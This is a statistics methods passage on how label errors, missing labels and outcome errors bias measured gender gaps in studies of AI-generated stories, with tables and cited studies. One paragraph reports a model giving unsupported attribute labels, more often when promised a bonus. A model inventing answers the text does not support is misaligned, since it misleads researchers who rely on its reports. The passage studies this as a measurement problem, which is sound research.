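A labeller with fixed sensitivity and specificity shrinks the measured difference more when one group is small. The table shows how two labellers change a true difference of 12 points. One labels 90% of each gender correctly, and the other labels 98.5% correctly.

| True share of women | Factor at 90% | Measured difference | Factor at 98.5% | Measured difference |
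| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 9.6 | 0.97 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 8.0 | 0.94 | 11.3 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 9.3 |

When few of the characters are women, mislabelled men make up much of the group labelled female. The group labelled male is still almost all men, but the measured difference shrinks anyway because it depends on the averages of both groups. In an occupation with very few women, even the better labeller gives a difference almost a quarter smaller than the true one.

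The factor can also be written in terms of shares:

factor = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × [true share × (1 − true share)] / [measured share × (1 − measured share)]

The first part, 0.8 for the weaker labeller, is the factor by which label errors shrink a difference between two shares. The second part is below 1 whenever the labelled groups are closer in size than the true groups. For the managers, it is 0.16 / 0.192, or 0.83, which lowers the overall factor from 0.8 to 0.665.

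This makes it risky to compare gender differences between models. Suppose training raises the share of women in a model's stories from 20% to 50%, while the true difference between its stories about women and men stays at 12 points. With the weaker labeller, the measured difference still grows from 8.0 to 9.6 points, which could be mistaken for the model treating women and men more differently.

### Random errors and other comparisons

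In a simple comparison of two groups, random label errors can only make a study understate the difference. This does not hold for analyses that take several variables into account, as many bias studies do. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) calls the belief that it always holds a widespread misconception.

For example, researchers might ask whether a model writes more about appearance in stories about nurses than in stories about engineers, apart from any effect of gender. Suppose occupation has no effect, and in both occupations stories about women average 62 points for appearance and stories about men average 50. Because 80% of the nurses but only 20% of the engineers are women, the researchers try to remove the effect of gender by comparing only nurses and engineers labelled female. If the labeller is right about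 90% of each gender, 97% of these nurses are women but only 69% of these engineers are. Stories about these nurses average 61.7 points, and stories about these engineers average 58.3. The study would report an effect of occupation that doesn't exist, because labelling errors left part of the effect of gender in the comparison.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

An error is outcome-dependent if its rate varies with the outcome even among characters of the same gender. Suppose a model writes 500 stories about women and 500 about men, and half the women and half the men have leading roles at work. The labeller's only mistake is to label 20% of the women in leading roles as male.

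| Group | Leaders | Others | Share of leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Men | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Labelled female | 200 | 250 | 44.4% |
| Labelled male | 300 | 250 | 54.5% |

The labels show a 10-point gap where there is none. A majority pronoun rule could mislabel female leaders as male if they have many male subordinates, whose pronouns outnumber theirs. A language model could do the same if it associates leadership with men.

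This distortion would be hard to foresee from the standard accuracy figures. The labeller is right about 95% of the characters, including all of the men and 90% of the women. Its predictive values are 1 for female labels and 0.91 for male labels, so the formula for unrelated errors gives a factor of 0.91 and an expected gap of zero.

The same labeller can reverse a real difference. If 55% of the women and 50% of the men are leaders, it labels 55 of the 275 female leaders as male. Leaders then make up 49.4% of the characters labelled female and 55.0% of those labelled male, so women's real lead of 5 percentage points is measured as a deficit of 5.5. At least 61% of the women would have to be leaders for the measured deficit to disappear. If only 45% of the women are leaders, their real deficit of 5 points is measured as about 15.

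Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of error. In terms of gender labels, it is:

measured difference = factor × true difference + a × (average for women labelled female − average for women labelled male) + b × (average for men labelled female − average for men labelled male)

The factor is the one for unrelated errors, and the two weights are:

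- a = predictive value of "female" × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − predictive value of "male") × sensitivity
- b = (1 − predictive value of "female") × specificity + predictive value of "male" × (1 − specificity)

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the average for women is the same whichever label they receive, and the same is true for men, so both added terms are zero. In the table, 44.4% of the women labelled female are leaders, compared with 100% of the women labelled male, a difference of −55.6 points. Multiplying this by the weight a, which is 0.18, gives the false gap of −10 points. The weight b is zero because the labeller labels every man correctly.

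Farahat also found errors of this kind in real data, though the labels did not concern gender. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat compared the pay of the two groups, adjusting for industry, experience level and type of work. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more. After correcting for label errors, Farahat estimated the difference at about 15%.

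The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught. It usually caught advertisements that mentioned remote work near the top but often missed long ones that mentioned it once in the middle or at the end, and long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

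Among the tenth of the advertisements where remote work was most common, using the model's labels reversed the pay gap. Jobs that the employer had marked as remote paid about 5% more than the others, but jobs that the model labelled remote paid about 3.5% less. The formula for unrelated errors predicts a gap of about 3% in favour of remote jobs. These figures are approximate because the employers' own marks also contain some errors.

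Labellers of fiction could make similar errors. A labeller may miss the protagonist's gender if a story reveals it only once, late in a long text, and long stories may differ from short ones in sentiment or in the roles they give their characters. As with shares, a larger sample wouldn't help. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the job data, the 95% confidence interval from the model's labels never contained the correct value.

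### Hard labels or probabilities

When a labeller gives a probability of each gender, researchers can apply a threshold to get a "hard" label, or they can use the probability as a weight. With weights, a story about a character named Leslie, who has a 0.77 probability of being female, would count as 0.77 of a story in the average for women and 0.23 in the average for men.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues worked out how each method distorts a difference. They studied race in US lending. Some kinds of lenders may not ask applicants about their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. Studies had found that inferring race this way exaggerated racial gaps, but the reason was unknown.

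The paper illustrates the problem with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. With a threshold of 50%, everyone in the high-income neighbourhood is labelled A and everyone in the low-income one is labelled B. The table shows the difference in approval rates between A and B under four lending policies. The first two policies come from the paper, and the other two extend its example.

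| Approved in high-income area | Approved in low-income area | True gap | Gap with hard labels | Gap with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| A 80%, B 70% | A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| A 80%, B 40% | A 80%, B 40% | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Under the first policy, only income determines who gets a loan. The 30 members of B in the high-income area all get loans, but their approvals count towards A. The 30 members of A in the low-income area are all refused, and their refusals count towards B. Hard labels overstate the gap because the mislabelled people have the outcomes typical of the group they were put into.

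Under the last policy, approval depends only on the group. People with the wrong label are still approved at their true group's rate, so label errors are unrelated to the outcome within each group. Both predictive values are 0.7, which gives a factor of 0.4 and shrinks the gap from 40 to 16.

Weights give the correct gap if members of A and B in the same neighbourhood have the same approval rate. They overstate the gap if B has a higher approval rate than A within neighbourhoods, as under the second policy, and understate it if A has the higher rate, as under the third and fourth. Under the fourth policy, weights shrink the gap even more than hard labels do, because everyone in a neighbourhood counts towards both groups.

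The paper's real data, about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, resembled the third policy. The researchers inferred race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small geographic area, and compared the results with the race applicants had reported. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of people without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Chen, Kallus and colleagues caution against choosing the lower threshold for its smaller error, which came from two biases that happened to offset each other.

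In a study of generated stories, occupations can have the same effect as the neighbourhoods. Suppose 70 of 100 nurses and 30 of 100 engineers are women, and a labeller marks every nurse as female and every engineer as male. If every story about a nurse mentions caring for someone and no story about an engineer does, the true difference between women and men is 40 percentage points. The measured difference is 100 points, which is actually the difference between nurses and engineers.

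Weighting characters by gender probabilities based on their names gives the right answer only if the model writes about women and men with the same name, such as Leslie, in the same way. A bias study usually can't assume this, because it is close to what the study sets out to test. If every character were called Leslie, the weighted averages for women and men would be identical, whatever the stories contained.

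### A test on 20,000 voters

Pipal and colleagues measured how much label errors distort a real difference, using race labels for real voters in North Carolina, one of the few US states whose voter records include self-reported race. They sampled 5,000 White, 5,000 Black and 5,000 Hispanic voters, 2,998 Asian voters and 2,000 who had given another answer. Various tools labelled each voter's race from the name and, in some cases, the address. The researchers then looked up the voters' party registration, which was available for 19,418 of them.

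According to the voters' own answers, 20.4% of the White voters and 73.3% of the Black voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of −52.9 percentage points (−0.529). Every tool's hard labels understated this gap by 36% to 65%. The accuracy figures in the table cover only voters who reported one of the four main categories and received a label.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Measured gap (points) | Understated by |
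| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3% | −33.8 | 36% |
| WRU, surname and census tract | 74.1% | −28.9 | 45% |
| pyethnicity | 78.5% | −27.2 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | −25.8 | 51% |
| WRU, surname only | 63.5% | −19.5 | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | −18.5 | 65% |

WRU relies on census counts of surnames, and pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter records. When given only surnames, WRU labelled 82% of the Black voters White. Its "White" group contained about 4,800 White voters, 4,100 Black voters and more than 3,000 others, and this mix raised the group's share of Democrats.

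The most accurate labeller came closest to the true gap, but accuracy was a poor predictor of how the others ranked. Qwen was ten points more accurate than WRU using surnames alone, but distorted the gap slightly more. WRU with census tracts was less accurate than pyethnicity or Gemini, but distorted the gap less than either. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, including mistakes about Asian and Hispanic voters, whereas the gap depends on which voters are labelled White or Black.

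Weighting by probability did worse than hard labels, understating the gap by 58% to 81%. This fits the fourth lending policy, because White and Black voters with the same surname often belong to different parties but get the same weight. The researchers also tested for outcome-dependent error by checking whether people of the same race were more likely to be Democrats if their surname was more common among Black Americans. They found no sign of it, though the test could easily have missed a weak link.

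The study shows that the shrinkage is large in practice when labels are poor, but not how large it is for gender in generated stories, where the better labellers make far fewer mistakes and there are usually two main groups. The labels also didn't always shrink a difference between the voters, as Haiku's labels overstated the gap in age.

### Errors in the outcome

A study can also label every character's gender correctly and still measure the outcome badly. These errors affect the comparison differently from label errors because they don't move stories from one group to the other. If stories about women truly score 12 points higher than stories about men, and a sentiment tool's errors average zero for both, the measured difference is still 12 on average but less precise. If the tool instead scores stories about women 3 points too high and stories about men correctly, the measured difference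 is 15, whether women are 5% of the characters or half of them.

Random errors in a yes-or-no outcome label shrink the measured difference by the same factor at any mix of women and men. Suppose software decides which characters are leaders and is right about 90% of the leaders and 90% of the others. A true difference of 12 points would then be measured as 9.6. If the errors were instead in equally accurate gender labels, the measured difference would be 9.6 points only if women were half of the characters, and 3.8 if they were 5%.

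Outcome errors that are more common for one gender can create a gap. This happened with GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages that Google published for testing coreference programs. Each passage has a pronoun and two names, and the program must decide which name the pronoun refers to, if either. The pronoun is feminine in half of the passages and masculine in the other half, and it makes clear which group a passage belongs to. The outcome is whether the program's answer matches a human-written answer key.

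In *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT*, Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2019) tested a program on GAP for a public competition. With the original answer key, its accuracy was 90.7% for masculine pronouns and 88.3% for feminine ones. Participants then found mistakes in the key, including 66 in the part used for testing (39 for feminine pronouns and 27 for masculine ones). With the corrected key, accuracy was 91.3% for masculine pronouns and 90.8% for feminine ones, so the gap fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5.

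The program hadn't changed, so most of its apparent bias came from errors in the answer key. But after the corrections, it still did worse on feminine pronouns as measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. Its log loss was 0.273 for feminine pronouns and 0.241 for masculine ones (lower is better), compared with 0.338 and 0.259 before the corrections.

The paper doesn't explain how participants found the mistakes in the key. If they mainly checked answers where their programs disagreed with it, they would have found the mistakes that lowered their programs' scores and missed those that raised them. The corrected accuracies could then be slightly too high.

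Automatic outcome labels carry the same risk on a larger scale. TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran a widely used toxicity classifier on 448,000 comments from news sites. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 92% of the comments, but it was more likely to label a harmless comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used the classifier's labels as the outcome, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, a relationship they couldn't detect with the human labels.

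Studies of generated stories can mislabel both gender and outcome, and the two errors may be linked if the same language model assigns both labels. In a story about a female engineer and her male boss, a model that mistakes the boss for the protagonist would wrongly label the protagonist as male and as a leader, because both labels describe the boss. Across many such stories, this mistake would add leaders to the male group even if the labeling model had no gender bias about leadership.

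## What happens when some texts get no gender label?

Leaving out the texts that a labeller can't label makes the labeller look more accurate. It can also bias a measured gender gap, even if every remaining label is correct. If 20% of the stories have no label, the true share of women could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, unless researchers assume something about the unlabelled stories. Some of these stories leave the character's gender open, so they have no missing label to fill in.

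### How a text ends up without a label

A story can drop out of a study for several reasons:

- The character has no name and no gendered pronoun, as in many first-person stories.
- The character's name isn't in the register that the name tool uses.
- The tool finds the name, but its confidence falls below the researchers' threshold.
- A language model judge answers "unclear" or "unknown".
- The judge refuses to answer, or gives an answer outside the study's categories.

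A label can be missing for reasons other than weak evidence. Pipal and colleagues found that language models almost never refused to label the gender of a name, and nearly all the missing gender labels were "Unknown". When asked for the race of real voters, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused for 21% of them and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. In a smaller test, adding each voter's county gave Haiku more evidence but cut the share of voters it labelled from 54% to 31%. The researchers suspect that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

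### Why accuracy rises as coverage falls

Suppose a labeller correctly labels 99% of 700 easy stories and 60% of 300 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of about 87%. If it leaves 200 randomly chosen hard stories unlabelled, its accuracy on the other 800 stories is about 94%, although none of its labels has improved.

This effect is visible in total accuracy, the share of all texts that receive a correct label. Total accuracy equals coverage multiplied by accuracy among the labelled texts, and in the example it falls from 87% to 75%. Total accuracy and accuracy among the labelled texts can rank the same options in opposite orders. When Pipal and colleagues tried different wordings on 200 Chinese names, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 26% of them after a plain request and got 94% of those right. It labelled 81% when asked which gender each name is more commonly associated with, and got 81% of those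 right. Total accuracy rose from about 24% to 66%.

Leaving some cases unlabelled can also make a labeller look more accurate than a rival. Haiku labelled the race of only some voters and was correct for 89.3% of them, while pyethnicity labelled every voter and was correct for 78.5%. But on the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was correct for 90.0%. When the researchers kept only pyethnicity's most confident labels, in the same number as Haiku's, 94.1% were correct.

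Researchers make the same trade-off deliberately when they set a confidence threshold, and the people they exclude may belong mostly to certain groups. Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues studied how women and men use public transport in Washington, DC (*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*). They inferred gender from the first names on 1.9 million registered fare cards, mainly with Genderize.io. For riders who had reported their gender in a survey, 94% of the labels were right.

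The tool gave lower confidence scores to the names of women and of Black and Asian riders. Accepting only labels with more than 90% confidence would have raised accuracy, but it would have excluded women and riders of colour disproportionately. The researchers therefore kept the threshold at 51%. This kept those riders in the data, but the tool mislabelled 14.6% of Asian women and 10.5% of Black women, compared with 3.0% of white men.

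A stricter confidence threshold doesn't always make labels more accurate for the groups with the most errors, even if those groups remain in the data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that dropping low-confidence cases raised average accuracy but could lower accuracy for the group where it was already lowest. When every group improved, the groups that already had high accuracy improved most.

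### When missing labels bias the result

For a share measurement, dropping the unlabelled texts does no harm if the labeller is equally likely to label women and men. Otherwise, even with perfect labels, the measured share is wrong:

share among labelled texts = (true share × coverage for women) / (true share × coverage for women + (1 − true share) × coverage for men)

If half the characters are women and the labeller assigns a gender to 70% of the women and 90% of the men, women make up 44% of the labelled characters.

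A comparison between genders can still be accurate when a labeller labels a larger share of one gender than the other, but not when the chance of being labelled depends on the outcome among characters of the same gender. Suppose half the stories about women score 70 for attention to appearance and half score 50, while stories about men average 50. The true difference is 10 points. A labeller that recognises women partly from descriptions of their clothes might label all of the higher-scoring stories about women but only half of the lower-scoring ones. The labelled stories about women then average 63.3, and the measured difference is 13.3 points.

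Comparisons between models can also mislead if one model's characters are easier to label. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with the names of real scholars. They compared 216 papers that included a statement on the gender balance of their references with 432 similar papers that didn't. Women's names made up 30.8% of the names cited in papers with statements and 23.8% in the others, a difference of 7.0 points. The share of men's names was about the same, but the share of names with no clear gender was 8.6 points lower in the papers with statements. If the extra unclear names in the other papers all belonged to women, the papers with statements would have cited a smaller share of women, by about 1.6 points.

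Similarly, a new version of a language model could appear to write about more women only because it gives them more recognisable names.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can work out how much the missing labels could matter without guessing why they are missing. Suppose a labeller labels 800 of 1,000 stories and 60% of those, or 480, are about women. If none of the other 200 stories is about a woman, the true share is 48%. If all of them are, it is 68%. The calculation assumes that every character is a woman or a man and that all 800 labels are correct. In general:

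- lowest possible share = coverage × share among labelled texts
- highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − coverage)

These limits are called worst-case bounds. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), they contain every value consistent with the observed data. Generating more stories doesn't narrow them, because the gap between them equals the share of texts without a label. Reporting 60% as the result amounts to assuming that women are also 60% of the unlabelled characters. A weaker assumption, that women are between 40% and 80% of the unlabelled characters, puts the true share between 56% and 64%, a narrower range than the worst-case bounds.

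The statistician William Cochran used the bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were too wide to be useful, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski, who pioneered their modern use, thinks their width shows how much a conclusion depends on assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that exact answers earn more attention, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend.

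In generated stories, the possible error from missing gender labels depends on how many characters get a label. US Social Security records contain the names of only 52.2% of the named characters in the English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected. If half of the characters with listed names were women, women could make up anywhere from 26% to 74% of all named characters, depending on the gender of the rest.

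In the transit data, only 3.3% of the cards had no label, so the bounds on women's share are tight. The tool labelled 46.6% of the cards as women's, and the share would be just under 50% if every unlabelled card also belonged to a woman. These bounds assume that every label is correct. In the survey, the tool mislabelled about 8% of women and 4% of men. If it made errors at the same rates on all the cards, women held about 50.5% of the labelled ones, which is above the upper bound.

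For a group comparison, the worst case depends on how the unlabelled stories divide between women and men at each value of the outcome. Suppose the outcome is whether a character has a leading role at work, and researchers know this for all 1,000 stories:

| | Labelled female | Labelled male | No label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | 240 | 192 | 100 |
| Others | 240 | 128 | 100 |

Among the labelled characters, 50% of the women and 60% of the men are leaders, so women are 10 points behind. If all the unlabelled leaders are women and all the other unlabelled characters are men, then 59% of women and 46% of men are leaders, and women are 13 points ahead. If the unlabelled leaders are all men and the others are all women, women are 28 points behind.

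The range is 41 points wide, about twice the share of missing labels, and it includes zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero as well. But if only 20 stories had no label, half of them about leaders, women would be between 7 and 12 points behind. The researchers could then report that women are leaders less often, whatever the gender of the unlabeled characters.

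### An age gap that more than doubled

Pipal and colleagues measured how missing race labels affected a comparison of the average ages of White and Black voters in North Carolina. White voters averaged 54.4 years old and Black voters 50.1, a gap of 4.3 years, according to the voters' self-reported race. Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 7.4), the largest error of any method tested, although Haiku had the highest accuracy among the voters it labelled. The voters were real people, and the size of the effect would differ for gender in stories.

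To find the cause, the researchers also calculated the gap for only the voters Haiku had labelled, but using the race those voters had reported:

| Voters included | Source of race | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Voters' own reports | 4.3 years |
| Labelled by Haiku | Voters' own reports | 8.7 years |
| Labelled by Haiku | Haiku's labels | 10.3 years |

The difference between the first two rows, 4.4 years, is the selection part of the bias. It comes entirely from which voters Haiku left unlabelled. The remaining 1.6 years are the misclassification part, which comes from wrong labels. In general:

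total bias = (gap from the labels − true gap among labelled cases) + (true gap among labelled cases − true gap among all cases)

The first bracket is misclassification and the second is selection. The true gap among labelled cases cancels out, so the two parts always add up to the total. To calculate them, researchers need to know the true category of every case, including the unlabelled ones, and they usually know this only in a test.

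The selection came mainly from Haiku's "Unknown" answers. The Black voters who received this answer averaged 55.0 years old, so leaving them out lowered the average age of the remaining Black voters and widened the gap. The Black voters for whom Haiku refused were younger than average, at 47.5, and leaving them out had the opposite effect. The "Unknown" answers may arise because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, but the study couldn't test this. Weighting the labelled voters to restore the right numbers of Black and White voters wouldn't help, because the labelled Black voters would still be too young on average.

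The researchers then filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's. This removed the selection part of the error, since no voter was left out, and the error in the age gap fell to 0.1 years. Misclassification remained, and the added labels were less reliable than the rest. Pyethnicity was right about only 66.6% of the voters that Haiku had left unlabelled. For the gap in Democratic registration, where misclassification had been the main problem, filling in the labels increased the error from 19 points to 26.

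### When "unknown" is the right answer

Worst-case bounds assume that every unlabelled character is a woman or a man whose gender the labeller failed to find, but fiction can leave gender open. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, 57.2% of the animals had no gendered pronoun, so worst-case bounds would put the share of female animals between 2.2% and 59.4%. Even a careful reader could not discover that an animal called only "the pig" was female, so the 57.2% is a finding about how the models write. People also left the animal's gender open in 46.7% of the stories they wrote for a similar prompt.

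Researchers still have to decide whether to count these stories when they calculate the share of female characters. The choice changes the order of the models:

| Model | No gender | Female, of all stories | Female, of stories with a gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
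| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

Claude had the largest share of female animals among all stories, but among stories that gave the animal a gender, OLMo3's share was more than twice Claude's. GPT-5.1 had the largest share of male animals among all stories, at 65.2%, while Mistral had the largest among stories that gave the animal a gender, at 99%.

The share of all stories shows how often a reader would meet a female animal, and the share of gendered stories shows which gender a model uses more often when it assigns one. Reporting only the share of all stories could hide a bias, because a model can lower its share of male animals by writing "it" more often, without adding any female ones. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral writing can make women less visible in this way.

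A single "unknown" category can also combine texts that leave gender open with texts whose gender the labeller missed. Che and colleagues' judge answered "unclear" both for stories in which human readers had found a gender and for a few non-binary protagonists. Dropping all "unclear" stories would have removed those non-binary characters from the results. Worst-case bounds make sense only for genders that the labeller missed. Non-binary characters and characters whose gender the text leaves open need their own categories.

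Pressing a language model for more labels can lead it to give labels that the text doesn't support. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave models short texts, such as one about a person who had joined a community choir. The texts gave no occupation, age, country or gender, so the only valid answer for each attribute was "cannot determine". When the person had a celebrity's name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when the name was invented. Of its unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against outside facts would not have exposed the error. Promising the model a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate of such labels by 12.4 percentage points. Characters in generated stories rarely share a celebrity's full name, but an instruction that discourages "unknown" could produce unsupported gender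 labels too.

The number of characters counted as ungendered also depends on what researchers accept as evidence of gender. Wang and Song's rule made "cannot determine" the right answer for gender even when the text contained a first name. A character called Emma with no pronoun would therefore count as ungendered, whereas a rule that accepts names would label the character female.

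## How should a labelling method be checked before its labels are used?

Before using a labeller, researchers should have people label a random sample of the study's own texts without seeing the automated labels, and compare the two sets of labels. Accuracy measured on other texts is a poor substitute, because error rates vary with the model, the prompt and the mix of women and men. A few hundred texts are enough to identify a bad labeller, but many more are needed to show that a labeller is equally accurate on two models' texts.

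### Define the label first

Gautam and colleagues say that researchers who use names should first decide whether they are studying names or people. Similarly, researchers studying generated text need to decide whether a first name alone counts as evidence of a character's gender.

The written rule must also cover how to identify the protagonist when two characters share a story, and how to treat "they". It needs one category for stories that don't specify gender and another for non-binary characters. People and software should follow the same rule, as they did in the check by Che and colleagues. Otherwise, a difference in definitions will look like a labelling error.

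Annotators can try the rule on a few dozen texts and revise it where they get stuck. Those texts can't be used to measure accuracy afterwards, because the rule was revised to fit them. If researchers reword a language model's instructions after seeing its mistakes on some texts, they can't use those texts to measure its accuracy either.

### Draw the sample from the study's own texts

A sample that matches the proportions of the whole collection can contain very few women. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* sampled 440 user names this way, and only 44 of them had a female label from the name tool. With 44 names, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

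The remedy is a stratified sample. Researchers divide the texts into groups, called strata, by model, prompt group and automated label (including "no label"), and draw texts at random from each. Four models, 60 occupations and 3 labels would give 720 strata, too many to draw enough texts from each. Grouping the occupations into mostly male, mixed and mostly female reduces the number to 36, and drawing 25 texts from each gives a sample of 900.

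A sample that deliberately includes extra texts from small strata no longer resembles the collection, so each text needs a weight:

weight = number of texts in the stratum / number sampled from it

Suppose a labeller marks 2,600 of 10,000 stories female and 7,400 male, and people read 200 of each. Each story they read from the female group then represents 13 stories, and each one from the male group represents 37.

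| | Stories read | Weight | Estimated stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, labelled female | 138 | 13 | 1,794 |
| Man, labelled female | 62 | 13 | 806 |
| Woman, labelled male | 5 | 37 | 185 |
| Man, labelled male | 195 | 37 | 7,215 |

The weighted sensitivity is 1,794 out of 1,979, or 91%, and the weighted specificity is 7,215 out of 8,021, or 90%. Without the weights, they would be 97% and 76%, and the labeller would appear to miss almost no women and mislabel about a quarter of the men.

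This sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the five women whom readers found among the stories labelled male. If they had happened to find two, the estimate would be 96%, and with eight it would be 86%. A researcher who cares about missed women should therefore read more of the stories labelled male, even though nearly all of them will be about men.

### Have two people read without seeing the labels

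Two people should label every sampled text independently. They should see only the text, because a reader who sees the automated label "female" beside a story about Robin Hale may look for reasons to agree with it. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own knowledge, hid the automated scores from its human auditor for this reason and made the comparison in a separate pass. Hiding the name of the model that generated the text also matters if the readers expect one model to be more biased than another.

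*From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), a paper on a public-sector text classifier, gave human experts three identical copies of 200 records with the automatic labels masked and banned them from using automated tools. An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer supplies a second automated label, which may share the first one's mistakes.

Human readers also guess. In the Stack Overflow study, crowd workers labelled 17 names that the name tool had left unlabelled, 14 as male and 3 as female. The researchers took this as a sign that people assume a man by default. One safeguard is to ask readers to mark the words that show the character's gender, and to use the label "unstated" if they can't find any.

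A third person then settles the disagreements, and must be allowed to choose "unstated". Researchers should keep the two original answers, since the final label doesn't show whether they differed.

It also helps to sort the labeller's mistakes by cause. The *MIRROR* auditor disagreed with 42 of 420 automated labels. *MIRROR* attributes only one of these disagreements to a genuine labelling error, and the others to ambiguous items or to software that had misread a model's answer. In a gender study, misread answers would still put stories in the wrong group, for example if a judge answered "female" and the software stored "male". But this kind of fault is easy to fix once someone notices it.

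### Make a separate table for each comparison

The basic result is a confusion matrix in counts, weighted and unweighted, for each model or prompt group the study compares. A single matrix for the whole collection can't show whether a labeller misses more women in one model's stories than in another's, an error that creates false gaps between models. Separate matrices also supply the error rates for any statistical correction.

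For a group comparison, researchers need to split the tables again by outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 characters, the labeller mislabelled a fifth of the women in leading roles and nobody else. Its sensitivity was 90% overall, which hid the difference between 80% for women in leading roles and 100% for the other women. If readers check 50 women from each group, the 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so they would probably detect the problem. When the outcome is a score, such as sentiment, researchers can divide the texts into low, middle and high scores before sampling.

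*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide based on uses of the English verb "consider", recommends a similar inspection when accuracy falls short. It advises researchers to check whether the errors are random or concentrated in particular constructions or parts of the data, because the remedy depends on the pattern.

### How many texts to read

Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, provides tables for choosing a sample from the width of the confidence interval that a researcher wants. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin is approximately:

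margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the proportion that the labeller gets right and n is the number of cases behind it.

| Estimate | Cases | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of 91% | 200 texts | ±4 points |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 100 women | ±6 points |
| Sensitivity of 90% | about 860 women | ±2 points |

Measuring sensitivity takes more reading than measuring accuracy because only the female characters count towards sensitivity. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* plans its medical study with a method by Buderer, which divides the number of cases needed by their share of the population. By the same calculation, if a fifth of the characters are women, finding 860 of them means reading about 4,300 randomly chosen texts.

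The number of texts to check hardly depends on the size of the collection. For a margin of error of one percentage point at an accuracy of 96%, the target in the guide to corpus annotation, the sample needs a little over 1,400 texts for a collection of 50,000 and almost the same number for one of 150,000.

A check that finds no errors only limits how high the error rate could plausibly be. Che and colleagues' judge never gave the opposite gender in 200 sampled stories, 25 from each of the eight combinations of model and generation method. If the true rate of such errors were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none in 200 random stories would be 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5%, so a rate of up to 1.5% is still plausible. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. For a single combination, finding no errors in 25 stories is compatible with an error rate of 11%.

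The smaller the gap a study reports, the more precisely it needs to estimate its labelling errors. Suppose readers check 100 female characters from each of two models and find that the labelling method has a sensitivity of 90% for both. The difference between the two sensitivities has a margin of error of about 8 points. If half the characters are women, a difference of that size would create a false gap of 4 points in the measured shares of women, and errors about men could add a similar amount. Together, these errors could explain all of a measured gap of 3 points, but not one of 20 points.

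These margins hold only if errors are independent, which they often aren't in generated text. If a model names a fifth of its characters Elara and the labeller mislabels that name, the researcher learns little more from 20 stories about Elara than from one. A sample spread over many prompts is better. For their main results, Che and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole occupations instead of single stories, and the same method works for error rates.

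### What agreement between readers shows

Researchers usually report how often two annotators agree and add Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. *Beyond kappa* explains how to calculate the chance part. For each category, multiply the proportion of texts that one annotator put there by the proportion that the other did, then add up the results. With observed agreement written as Po and chance agreement as Pe:

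kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The same level of agreement can give very different kappas. In each row of this table, two annotators agree on 94 of 100 characters, and both label the same number of characters female.

| Characters | Both say female | Only one says female | Both say male | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half women | 47 | 6 | 47 | 0.88 |
| Few women | 2 | 6 | 92 | 0.37 |

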